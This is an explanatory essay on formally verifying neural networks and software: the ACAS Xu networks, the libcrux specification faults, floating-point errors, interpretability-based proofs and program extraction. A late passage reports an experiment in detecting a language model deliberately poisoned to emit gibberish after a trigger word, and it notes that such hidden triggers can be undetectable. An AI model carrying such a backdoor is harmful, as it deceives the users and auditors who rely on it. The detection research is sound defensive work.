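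We can learn little about the networks from these violations. Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder and is descending at 28.5 feet per second. Even if the pilot immediately pulls up as hard as the problem allows, the gap shrinks to 106 feet after one second and 93 feet after two, so no advice from a network or a table could prevent the violation. The same is true at 25.5 feet per second, and these two speeds account for four of the five violations. In all five, the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally, so none is a near-collision.

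Other problems remain hard. None of the tools could verify a controller that docks a spacecraft, mainly because the spacecraft's speed limit depends nonlinearly on its distance from the target. The verification results have hardly changed since 2025, although one tool became much faster. No controller in the competition has more than about 1,000 neurons.

Training greatly affects verification time. Two networks of the same size steer a robot around an obstacle, one trained in the standard way and the other trained to cope with uncertainty about the robot's state. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard network and 2.3 seconds to verify the other.

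### Effects of form, objective and property

The comparison between table and networks is inexact because Jeannin and colleagues checked a table of vertical advisories, while Bak and Tran checked networks that give horizontal ones. Julian and Kochenderfer had both forms of each system but wrote proofs only for the networks. Bak and Tran's search only requires running the controller, so someone could also apply it to the ACAS Xu table to learn which of the networks' near-collisions came from the table.

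Some of the faults almost certainly come from building the function as trained networks. The error that property 8 exposed is one, since the table gave different advice. Another appeared in a near-collision that Bak and Tran traced to the intruder's angle. An intruder directly behind the aircraft is at both −180 and 180 degrees. When the angle jumped from one to the other, a few seconds before the near-collision, the advice changed from "weak left" to "strong right". A table computed from the laws of motion should have the same scores for both angles, because they describe the same situation, but training doesn't guarantee that a network will.

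The table also makes it easier to reason about what happens between checked points. An interpolated score is a weighted average of the scores at the surrounding entries, so if "climb" has the best score at all of them, it also has the best score everywhere in between. For a network, agreement at the corners of a region does not guarantee agreement inside it, so a verifier has to bound the network's output there.

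Other faults come from the design that the table and the networks share. In one of Bak and Tran's cases, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, and the two aircraft still nearly collided. Bak and Tran suggest giving the system a longer range or adding the advisory "do not turn". A table with the same range and the same five advisories might well fail too. Optimisation can produce dangerous advice without any network, as the "do not climb" error shows.

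The choice of property to verify matters at least as much as whether the system is a table or a network. The same table had about 15 billion failures by one standard and fewer than a billion by another. The networks passed most checks on single decisions, but a search over whole flights found near-collisions within a minute. Jeannin and colleagues had to define safe advice even though the table was explicit, and their definition applies equally well to a network.

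An engineer can also give a network some of the table's advantages. If the aircraft's software included the rounding that Bak and Tran used for their analysis, the networks would behave like a large lookup table, and a computer could check every case that can arise in the model. The rounding would make the advice slightly less precise, but the networks would still fit in 3 megabytes.

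## Whether the specification and the world model can be trusted

A proof about any of these systems is only as reliable as its premises. Advocates of explicit design think people can usually get the premises right, at least if they write them down and check them. Those who rely on measured performance point out that a crash rate includes the effect of every wrong premise, noticed or not.

### Defining a pedestrian

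Nobody has written a formula that takes the pixels of an image and returns whether it shows a pedestrian. Suppose a car's camera has a field of view of about 55 degrees and takes images of 1,000 by 600 pixels. A person 100 m away fills about 80 of the 600,000 pixels. When a cloud covers the sun, nearly every pixel changes but the person is still visible. When the person steps behind a parked van, only those 80 pixels change, and the correct answer becomes "no". The formula's output would have to stay the same in the first case and change in the second, for all clothing, postures, weather and backgrounds.

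A hand-written pedestrian detector would have the same problem, so the difficulty comes from the task rather than from learning. Engineers use learning here because people can label pictures even though they can't state the rule they follow. The labelled pictures then serve as the specification, but they cover only a finite set of images, and a proof of correctness requires the right answer for every image the camera might take.

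Local robustness avoids this problem by requiring only that the network give the same answer after small changes to its input. That answer needn't be right, so a network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust. Researchers can rule out such cases by counting only images that the network classifies correctly, but the result still covers only small changes to labelled images.

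Robustness can be the wrong property to require. At night, a distant person in dark clothes may differ from the road behind them by fewer than 8 steps of brightness out of 255. A network that is robust to changes of up to 8 steps must give the same answer with and without the person, so it is wrong about one of the two images.

It is more useful to start from the whole car and require the detector to report every person within the 42.8 m that the braking monitor needs. But proving this about a network that receives pixels would take a world model of how people, rain, headlights and lenses produce images, which is about as hard to write as the missing formula.

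### Faults in a verified cryptographic library

Specifications should be much easier to write for cryptography, because a published standard gives formulas for what the program must compute. But a 2026 dispute over libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library, showed that people make mistakes even there.

The library includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a related standard for digital signatures. A tool called hax translates the Rust code into F*, a language for machine-checked proofs. Cryspen's team then proves that parts of the code match a specification, also written in F*, but other parts have no proof.

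In late 2025, libcrux silently produced wrong results on some platforms. Symbolic Software (2026), a consultancy that sells cryptographic audits, reported further faults in February 2026 and asked what "high assurance" meant. In one of these faults, a 32-bit counter in a companion library could return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, and the encryption would then reuse numbers that must never repeat.

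Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), which discusses two of the faults, both in code without proofs. One was in a substitute that Bhargavan had written for a special processor instruction, and which never ran on the machines used for testing. The other was in a wrapper around older code. Bhargavan added that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and expressed interest in hearing of any.

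Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* answered with three faults in the specification and proofs for ML-KEM. (CE Labs took over Cryspen's cryptographic engineering when it became a separate company in June 2026, according to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026).)

The simplest of the three concerns rounding. ML-KEM shortens some numbers to d bits before sending them, and the receiver expands each shortened number y to 3,329 × y / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. To round a division this way, a program adds half the divisor before dividing and then drops the remainder. The divisor here is 2ᵈ. The specification instead added 1,664, which is right for the opposite operation, where the divisor is 3,329. For d = 4 and y = 1:

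- The standard gives (3,329 + 8) / 16, which rounds down to 208.
- The specification gave (3,329 + 1,664) / 16, which rounds down to 312.

It also expanded 0 to 104. Symbolic Software says the specification disagreed with the standard on every input, but with 11 bits, the two agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs.

The second fault was that the specification of encryption omitted a step, so it added polynomials written in two incompatible forms. The third was a lemma stating that 12-bit values, which go up to 4,095, fit in a single bit.

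In each case the running program was right and the specification or proof was wrong. A checker should have rejected all three, but the build process skipped the relevant proofs by default. The project's documentation still listed the modules as verified. Bhargavan wrote that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated run that turned on the slow proofs.

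Symbolic Software also argues that finished proofs would only have shown that the program matches the wrong definition. That can't be right for the rounding error, because the program didn't match that definition, so an attempt to finish the proof would have failed and exposed the mistake. The danger is greater when a person or an AI agent writes the program from the faulty specification, because the program will match it and the proof will succeed. Running the specification on known examples is an easy way to catch such errors, and here a single test with the input 0 would have been enough.

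Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) reports two places where the ML-DSA code violates the standard, and a more worrying fault in the proofs, which describe a processor's multiplication instruction incorrectly. Proofs about code that uses the instruction assume this description is correct, so a checker can accept a false conclusion.

In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts 13 faults in Cryspen's libraries. Nine were in code without proofs, including a mix-up over byte order that made Signal fail to decrypt some messages. Four were in specifications and proofs. None was in code fully proved against a correct specification, which is some evidence that completed proofs work, but users could not easily tell which code met that standard. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library and says projects differ in how well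 they document the limits of their proofs and whether they run the proofs automatically. In a later paper, *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi argues that hax's translation into F* can distort security properties.

According to Bhargavan, the older library HACL* consists of about 135,000 lines generated from verified code and 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the unverified C, though it makes up little more than 1% of the total. Bhargavan helped write the library and gives no exact counts, but the pattern matches what Csmith found in CompCert.

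Checking code against a specification also catches errors that tests miss. Apple verified its own implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are part of a library on more than 2.5 billion devices. Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) reports that this verification found a missing step in an early version of the ML-DSA code, which could produce wrong output in rare cases. Conventional testing would probably not have found the error.

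A program can match the standard perfectly and still be insecure if the standard is weak. Whether the standard is good enough is a question of validation. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (thezvi) quotes the company's statement that the algorithm is faster than earlier methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that a group of cryptographers found no practical break. A practical break would have made every verified implementation insecure, even though the proofs of correctness would still have held.

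### De Millo, Lipton and Perlis

The rounding error stayed in libcrux's specification for 18 months. An old argument about proofs helps to explain how that can happen.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, restate it, generalise it and use it in other work, not because of logic alone. Even then, mathematicians can be wrong for years. Heawood found the flaw in Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem 11 years after it was published. Proofs about programs, they said, are so long and dull that nobody will read them or build on them, so people must either believe them blindly or not at all. They also thought that the specifications of many real programs were too complicated, and changed too often, for verification to be worth the trouble.

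The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in the same year with *Letter to the Editor*. In a later note on that reply, he credits the paper with excellent observations but says it reached wrong conclusions about verification. He says it presented a choice between sensible engineering that ignores verification and an unrealistic view held only by naive supporters of verification, though he admits there were quite a few of them.

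Proof assistants have since resolved the objection about unread proofs. De Millo and colleagues mention that in 1945 Rademacher thought he had settled the Riemann hypothesis, and that *Time* magazine reported the result before his proof turned out to be wrong. The 17-million-line proof of 2026 is far less readable than Rademacher's work, but people trust it because a small program checked every step.

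The argument is stronger when applied to specifications. No proof assistant can compare a specification with what people want, so someone has to read it, and one reading may not be enough. Mathematicians find errors in a definition largely by using it. Almost nobody used libcrux's formal specification, because the proofs that depended on it didn't run. The Signal proof has about 26,000 trusted lines of specification and processor model, which could contain similar errors. The best protection is probably the kind of use that De Millo and colleagues described, with several teams testing the same specification, proving things from it and building on it.

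### The wet road and Fetzer's objection

The braking monitor's specification, that the car must not hit the obstacle, is easy to understand. The monitor's weak point is its world model, which assumes a dry road. Even a wet road can cut braking from 5 to 3 m/s², which raises the necessary gap from 42.8 m to about 70 m. The theorem remains true under the dry-road assumption, but it doesn't cover this case.

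In *Program verification*, Fetzer (1988) made the general version of this objection, arguing that people can prove things about algorithms but not about the physical machines that run them. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

Ten researchers protested to the journal in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They called the article a "straw man", saying that verification researchers had never promised an absolute guarantee about hardware and had described the limits of their proofs in many papers. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Dijkstra had written as if proofs gave certainty, and denied having called verification useless. Fetzer's point was that nobody should pursue verification in the false belief that it can guarantee how a program will perform.

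Ladkin's *Fetzer* (2019) gives a much shorter refutation of the claim that verifying a real program is impossible. If the specification is always true, every program meets it, and the proof takes one step. This is correct, but such a specification rules nothing out. Once a specification forbids something a machine could physically do, whether a program meets it depends on the machine, which was Fetzer's point. libcrux's faulty description of a multiplication instruction is a small example of this dependence.

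By the end, the two sides agreed on the logic and differed mainly over whether anyone had claimed more. The proof's value for the car depends on how well engineers can support the premise about braking. They can't prove that premise, so they have to measure it, for example with emergency stops on randomly chosen roads, and the 3/n bound applies. The proof can't show that the car is safer than the premise allows. But testing brakes is far easier than waiting for crashes, and the measurements stay valid when developers retrain the controller.

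A world model can also allow for too much. Suppose a self-driving car and an oncoming car are 10 m apart on a two-lane road, each travelling at 20 m/s. The oncoming driver could swerve across and hit the self-driving car within a quarter of a second, and no controller could prevent it. If the world model allows for this, a verifier will report a possible crash whatever the self-driving car does. A useful model has to assume that oncoming drivers stay in their lane, which is an assumption about people that is sometimes false.

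### Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI

Guaranteed Safe AI, proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues, needs world models that cover much more than a road. Critics argue that nobody will soon have good enough models for the most important threats.

Critics point to the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the code wouldn't make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. The critics estimate that programming faults account for only about a fifth of the risk in a Mars mission. Driverless cars don't come with a proof that they will never crash, even though companies would profit enormously from one.

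Biology is even harder. The critics say that to prove a new DNA sequence is harmless, a model would have to predict its effects in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Even a perfect model would need detailed measurements of the body it describes. Someone would also have to check that the machine on the laboratory bench matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects, and people who use a chatbot over the internet can't do that.

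Defenders reply that critics attack the most ambitious version of the idea and treat every proposal as if it made the same claims. For example, a DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it will never make certain listed pathogens, and that proof doesn't require simulating a body. Other modest examples are a computer that nobody can log into without the right password, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set date.

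The reply is convincing for those examples, since a program can compare an order with a list exactly. The proof would not cover pathogens missing from the list, and it might not cover customers who order a genome in short pieces from several companies. Dalrymple and colleagues also hoped to bound the risk of harmful uses in general, and the critics' objection still applies to that goal. A cautious model could avoid simulating bodies by treating every unfamiliar sequence as dangerous, but it would reject a great deal of legitimate research.

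The critics also predicted that AI would help with proofs long before it helped much with models of the physical world. So far, that looks right. AI agents now write most of the proof in large software projects, and ARIA has shifted its focus from physical systems to cybersecurity.

### Rounding errors

Proofs about networks also depend on the computer's arithmetic matching the exact real-number arithmetic that most verifiers assume. Szász and colleagues showed that this premise can fail. Networks usually run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, and the computer rounds after each operation.

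The order of operations then matters. In exact arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is 1. A computer that uses 32-bit floating-point numbers and works from left to right gets 0, because 100,000,001 has too many digits and rounds back to 100,000,000. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. Software libraries choose whichever order is faster on the available hardware, so the same network can give different answers on two machines. A verifier's proof that the output is always at least 1 would then be false on one of them.

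Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give a less artificial example. SoftSign, a function used in some networks, is

x / (1 + |x|)

In exact arithmetic, x/(1 + x) never decreases as x grows from 0. In 32-bit arithmetic, its value is 0.9375 at x = 15 but falls to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. This happens because floating-point numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below. Adding 1 to the slightly larger x gives a number above 16 that the computer can't represent, so it rounds the result up, which makes the denominator too large and the quotient too small.

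An engineer can often account for rounding error by proving a slightly stricter bound than necessary. If rounding changes the output by at most 0.001 and the output must stay below 10, a proof that the exact output stays below 9.99 is enough. This requires a valid bound on the rounding error for the actual code and hardware. The error is usually small for a network with ordinary weights, but someone trying to defeat a verifier can choose weights that make it large.

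The direct approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. To test whether existing tools can do this, Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 verification problems in C, nearly all with known answers. The problems range from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Eight general-purpose software verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time for each problem. On average, they answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest.

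| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | Wrongly declared safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the errors were false alarms, which waste an engineer's time but don't certify anything unsafe. Only PeSCo declared faulty programs safe, in ten of its 34 "safe" verdicts. The low number of correct answers is the bigger problem. The average verifier solved 42% of the problems about single layers, but only 3% of those about controllers trained by reinforcement learning and none of those about another set of networks from VNN-COMP. These networks have at most 512 neurons. α,β-CROWN handles networks thousands of times larger, but VNN-COMP evaluates its answers assuming exact arithmetic.

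A side result of the study suggests that rounding seldom matters for ordinary networks. When Manino and colleagues translated VNN-COMP problems into C, 206 of the 208 with known counterexamples still had one that worked in 32-bit arithmetic. This is weaker evidence about proofs, because rounding could break a property that holds by a tiny margin.

Publishing problems with known answers also improves the verifiers. Releasing an earlier version of the benchmark led ESBMC's developers to find a serious error in an algorithm unrelated to networks. On the new benchmark, the older ESBMC gives 295 wrong answers and the 2024 version gives none. The 2025 version solves more problems but gets ten wrong.

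Rounding and number formats cause errors in explicitly engineered systems too. Manino and colleagues mention a conversion error that destroyed a $370 million rocket. But programmers writing explicit code can often avoid fractions. ML-KEM's arithmetic uses whole numbers, so the proofs about it describe exactly what the processor should compute.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Records of real failures would show which premises deserve trust. After each failure of a system with a proof, investigators would find out whether the system had violated a proved property, and if so, whether the premises were true:

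| Finding | Where the fault lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It violated a proved property, and the premises were true | the proof or the verifier | a program that PeSCo wrongly declared safe |
| It violated a proved property because a premise was false | the world model or another part of the trusted base | the car on a wet road |
| It kept every proved property and still did harm | the specification | a robust network that misses a pedestrian |
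| The failure began in a part without a proof | the coverage of the proof | the counter in libcrux's companion library |

Engineers can test a specification by checking whether it forbids what happened in past incidents. The braking monitor's specification would do badly on this test, because it only forbids hitting what is in front. In most of the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang studied, another vehicle hit the driverless car from behind. A monitor that brakes hard in every uncertain situation could fully meet its specification and cause more of these crashes.

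The failure counts are useful only alongside how much code each category covers, how long that code has been in service and how hard people have looked for faults in it. For instance, Symbolic Software's search of libcrux gives little evidence of how common such faults are in libraries nobody has searched. If most failures begin in parts without proofs, as in libcrux and HACL*, extending the proofs would prevent many of them. But if false premises cause most failures, better measurements of roads, sensors and human behaviour would help much more than further proof.

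## Whether size or obscurity puts proof out of reach

Even with a correct specification and world model, someone still has to find a proof, which is usually much harder for a trained network than for cryptographic library code. The difficulty may be inherent to neural networks, as Nusser seemed to think in 2009. Or it may arise because today's networks are large and have no readable structure for a proof to follow, in which case better tools and better-organised networks could help.

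### The worst cases

Every ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them, like those for ACAS Xu, has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. That is too many to check one at a time, and probably no method can always avoid an enormous search. Katz and colleagues proved that determining whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but a fast way of finding solutions would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

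The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false", and the question is whether any choice of true and false meets them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, this formula gives 1 if the example condition holds and 0 if it doesn't:

1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

The ReLU is 1 only when c is 1 and both a and b are 0, the only case that breaks the condition. A puzzle with 100 conditions becomes a network that adds up 100 such outputs, with some extra units to keep every input close to 0 or 1. The total can come close to 100 only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution.

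Programs in general are harder to verify. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack. One such property is never outputting a number above 10. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P, ignores the result and then outputs 11. The new program violates the property exactly when P stops, so a verifier that always answered correctly would also solve Turing's problem. Such questions are undecidable, so a sound verifier for programs must sometimes answer "unknown" or run forever. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could check all its states, but a single kilobyte of memory has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible states.

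Being explicit therefore gives a system no advantage in the worst case. The theoretical difference comes from loops. A program with 300 "if" statements in a row and no loops can have 2³⁰⁰ paths, just like the network. A recurrent network, which feeds its earlier results back in, can be as hard to verify as a program with loops. Bollig's notes include a proof that it is undecidable whether such a network accepts at least one input.

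Few real systems are as hard to verify as the worst case. When Katz and colleagues proved a property of 41 of the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex made about 37,000 case splits per network, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible in the worst case. It often needed to split on only about a tenth of the ReLUs to settle the rest.

Programs usually avoid the worst case because their programmers had a reason to expect them to work. The loop that computes a remainder stops because r shrinks on every pass, and the proof only has to state that reason. The team behind seL4 went further and left out features that would have made the proof harder. Ordinary training does not build such reasons into a network, although certified training favours weights that are easier to bound.

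### 100,000 rules

In its 2013 post, MIRI wrote that a logical system with 200 rules might be clearer than a Bayesian network (a graph of variables linked by probabilities) with 200 nodes, but questioned whether this would still be true with 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. People can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability of any statement, which they can't necessarily do with the rules.

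Whether a system can be proved correct depends largely on how its rules interact. A system with 200 rules has 19,900 pairs that might conflict, while one with 100,000 has about 5 billion. If the designers divide the 100,000 rules into 1,000 modules of 100 and state exactly what each module requires and delivers, a reviewer has to consider about 5 million pairs of rules within modules and 500,000 pairs of modules. That is roughly 900 times fewer pairs. Without such divisions, people can read any individual rule and still not know what the system will do.

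Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, trained a small four-layer transformer to find the most frequent character in a string. They also proved that, if one component behaves linearly, a transformer of this type translates exactly into a program in a simple language. For this transformer, the program has 16,201,616 lines. It is explicit, but nobody could learn much by reading it. They then removed every line that made little difference to the answers, which left three lines that count the characters and choose the one with the highest count.

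People also found the dangerous "do not climb" advice in the aircraft collision-avoidance table through simulation and proof rather than by reading its 648 billion entries. These cases suggest that a very large explicit system without structure is about as obscure as a neural network.

### Proofs from reverse engineering

If structure is what matters, people may be able to find some in a trained network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a network's weights implement. A correct explanation of that algorithm should shorten a proof about the network, much as a programmer's knowledge of a loop shortens a proof about a program.

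In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied 151 tiny transformers with about 8,300 parameters each. Each transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. They tried to prove a lower limit on its accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs, a much broader property than robustness around one input.

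They found that the transformers give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copy what they attend to. For the input 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets just over half of the attention, so the output is 50.

This explanation reduces the number of cases to check. Because attention produces a weighted average of the copied numbers, if the transformer is right when the numbers other than the largest and the last are all the same, it is also right when they are mixed. The proof can therefore cover combinations of three numbers instead of four. Proofs that take less computation cover only combinations of two and assume the worst case for everything else.

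| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two, with careful bounds | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Combinations of two, with simpler bounds on sums | about 2 million | 34.9% |
| Combinations of two, with a crude bound on one minor component | about 2 million | 0.0003% |

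The second proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. This is good evidence that understanding a network can replace a great deal of computation. But the gain is fragile. In the last row, a crude bound on a component that hardly affects the transformer's answers removes almost all of the guarantee.

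Such proofs can also show which of several explanations is right. Two teams had published different accounts of how networks learn to combine rearrangements, such as two ways of shuffling five objects. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to turn each account into a proof and got no useful guarantee from either. A proof based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. But it was only three times as fast as running a network on all 14,400 inputs, and it could not guarantee 95% accuracy for the remaining networks, even though they all had the same simple task.

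### Errors that add up

An explanation of a network never matches its weights exactly, and a proof has to assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. If 100 errors are each at most 0.01, their total could be 1, though it is usually around 0.1 if their signs are random. Gross and colleagues expect this problem to get worse in larger networks.

Layers make this worse. Suppose a layer can magnify any difference in its input by at most a factor K. Then

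error after the layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

If K is 2, meaning each layer can at most double an error, an error of 0.001 could grow to about a million over 30 layers. The actual error may stay small, but proving that it does requires a reason, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a formula of this kind to automatically build proofs, which people had previously written by hand for every model and task. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers with a single list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method gives meaningful bounds for individual layers of a language model with 33 million parameters, but not for the whole model. Much of the error arises when several features affect the same unit. Penalizing such overlaps during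 the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder described the model almost as accurately as before.

Another response is to give up the worst-case guarantee. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating typical behaviour instead. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu developed this idea in 2022 at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded Gross and colleagues' work. The estimate comes from a heuristic explanation, which treats quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. For the 100 errors, the estimate would start at about 0.1 instead of 1. It would rise towards 1 if someone noticed that all the errors had the same sign.

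A good heuristic estimate could be very useful for failures too rare to find by sampling, but it isn't a proof. The presumption of independence can be badly wrong, as it was for Knight and Leveson's 27 versions of one program. An adversary who hides a trigger in a network creates a connection that nobody has noticed, so the first estimate would probably miss it.

### Extracting a program

People can avoid much of this difficulty if they can replace the network with a short program. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built a method that does this automatically for small recurrent networks. For example, one network adds two binary numbers, reading one digit of each at a time. Its internal state could take any value, but about 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can store two bits, the digit just written and the carry. The method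 tabulates the transitions between clusters, searches for short formulas that reproduce the table, and writes them in Python.

The method produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, working directly from examples, solved 30 but missed 13 that the method solved. Engineers can apply ordinary program verification to a program the method produces and then use that program instead of the network.

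Huang and colleagues had mixed results with transformers. Their method worked on the models for all eight algorithmic tasks where a model trained on short inputs also handled longer ones, and failed for the three tasks where no model did. For simple formal languages, such as correctly nested brackets, it worked on nine of the 14 that generalised and none of the three that didn't. It seems that when a small transformer has learned a general rule, people can often recover the rule. (*Weights to Code* (2026) extracts readable programs from a special type of transformer, the Discrete Transformer.)

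Huang and colleagues count a program as successfully extracted from a network if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of random inputs. That is enough to learn roughly how the network works, but a property proved of the program could fail for the network on up to one input in ten. They also think a whole language model is unlikely to have a simple program of this kind, because its training data is so varied, though parts of the model might.

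### Networks with written weights

Two networks of the same shape can have very different internal structures. Researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a small network directly, without training it. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the experiment with the computer game Breakout. Astra set only 4% of the network's 20,486 weights to anything other than zero, and most of those are large, so the units act as switches. A network of the same shape trained on the same game uses nearly all its weights, and they are typically about a hundredth as large.

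Goworek and colleagues then gave the written network to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and told them to translate it into Python without running it. Each took a few minutes. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The programs also showed that the network predicts where the ball will land and ignores the bricks. The two models could do this even when told nothing about the game. So a network can be quite easy to read if its weights follow a plan. The match has only been tested, not proved, but the network has just 64 ReLUs, so existing verifiers could probably prove it for every possible board.

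Astra did much worse at reading trained networks. For three new games, it worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes but not the action that hits a mole. A simple heatmap of the first layer's weights also shows people most of that layout. This bears on another of MIRI's questions, how much transparency depends on the inspection tools, because a good display can make positions obvious without revealing the rules.

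Writing the weights instead of training them can also reduce accuracy. On handwritten digits, Astra's networks averaged 50%, compared with 97% for trained networks and 82% for comparing each image with the average picture of each digit. Breakout has a short winning strategy that people can state, but nobody knows a short rule for recognising digits. Some of the obscurity of trained networks may therefore come from the tasks people give them, and reverse engineering can't find a short explanation of digit recognition if none exists.

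### Explanations of language models

No one has extracted a complete program from a language model, because the models are far too large. Researchers often study them through replacement networks, which imitate one part of the model using features that people can label, such as "disease" or "workplace". *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests whether the labels stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. In the paper's example, a request to grow a pathogen activates features about pathogens. Replacing one word with a synonym makes features about workplace culture the strongest, so an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

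Ladner and Althoff measured how many of the 20 strongest features remained after the input text was reworded, in five families of models. In the worst layer, replacing one word left roughly 8 to 16 of them, and a full paraphrase left roughly 2 to 11. Some of this change reflects a real change in the model's behavior, since GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, predicts a different next word after 21% of the one-word replacements. Ladner and Althoff also cite the more basic criticism that automatic labels for the features of models with random weights score about as well as labels for trained models.

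They nevertheless used a network verifier to bound how far a replacement can differ from the layer it imitates, for every input in a set around a sentence. For GPT-2 the difference was substantial, and larger in later layers. Retraining one replacement network with verification in mind reduced the bound by about 90%, but they still could not guarantee that more than two or three of the 20 strongest features would remain. Verifying the whole model requires the outputs of each verified block to fall within the inputs verified for the next. So far they don't. At one layer of GPT-2, the verified set is about five times too small. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise extends findings about attention from a single input to a limited set of similar inputs.

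Partial explanations can still help find problems. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two language models with 190 million parameters, one of which they had trained to write gibberish after a trigger word. Astra could read the weights but not run any code. It identified the poisoned model in all ten attempts when they had mixed the poison in throughout training. When they had added it at the end, Astra succeeded in seven of ten, which could be luck. It never found the trigger or worked out what the trigger did. Such a warning would be useful to an investigator, but a regulator couldn't treat a clean result as a guarantee that a model hasn't been poisoned.

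### What AI-written proofs change

AI agents can now write millions of lines of proof about software, and they should be able to help with proofs about neural networks too. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies for one simple task, and agents could do much of the work of devising such strategies for many tasks and models. Ladner and Althoff have already used AI to formalise their theorems in Lean.

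But agents can succeed only if a proof of manageable length exists. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean checked in November 2026 has about 17 million lines. At one case per line, a proof that long would cover every combination of only 24 ReLUs. The proofs about Signal's protocol are long too, but people designed the protocol to be secure and had reasons to think it was. Agents can spell out such reasons in enormous detail. For a trained network, they would first have to discover why it works, and Astra's attempts to read trained weights suggest that they are not yet good at this. In some networks the reason may be impossible to find, as Goldwasser and colleagues showed for hidden triggers under standard cryptographic assumptions.

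Agents may help more by changing the network. They could use certified training, or replace parts of the network with code where a short program does the same job. Code is less likely to help with tasks like recognising digits, for which no good program is known.

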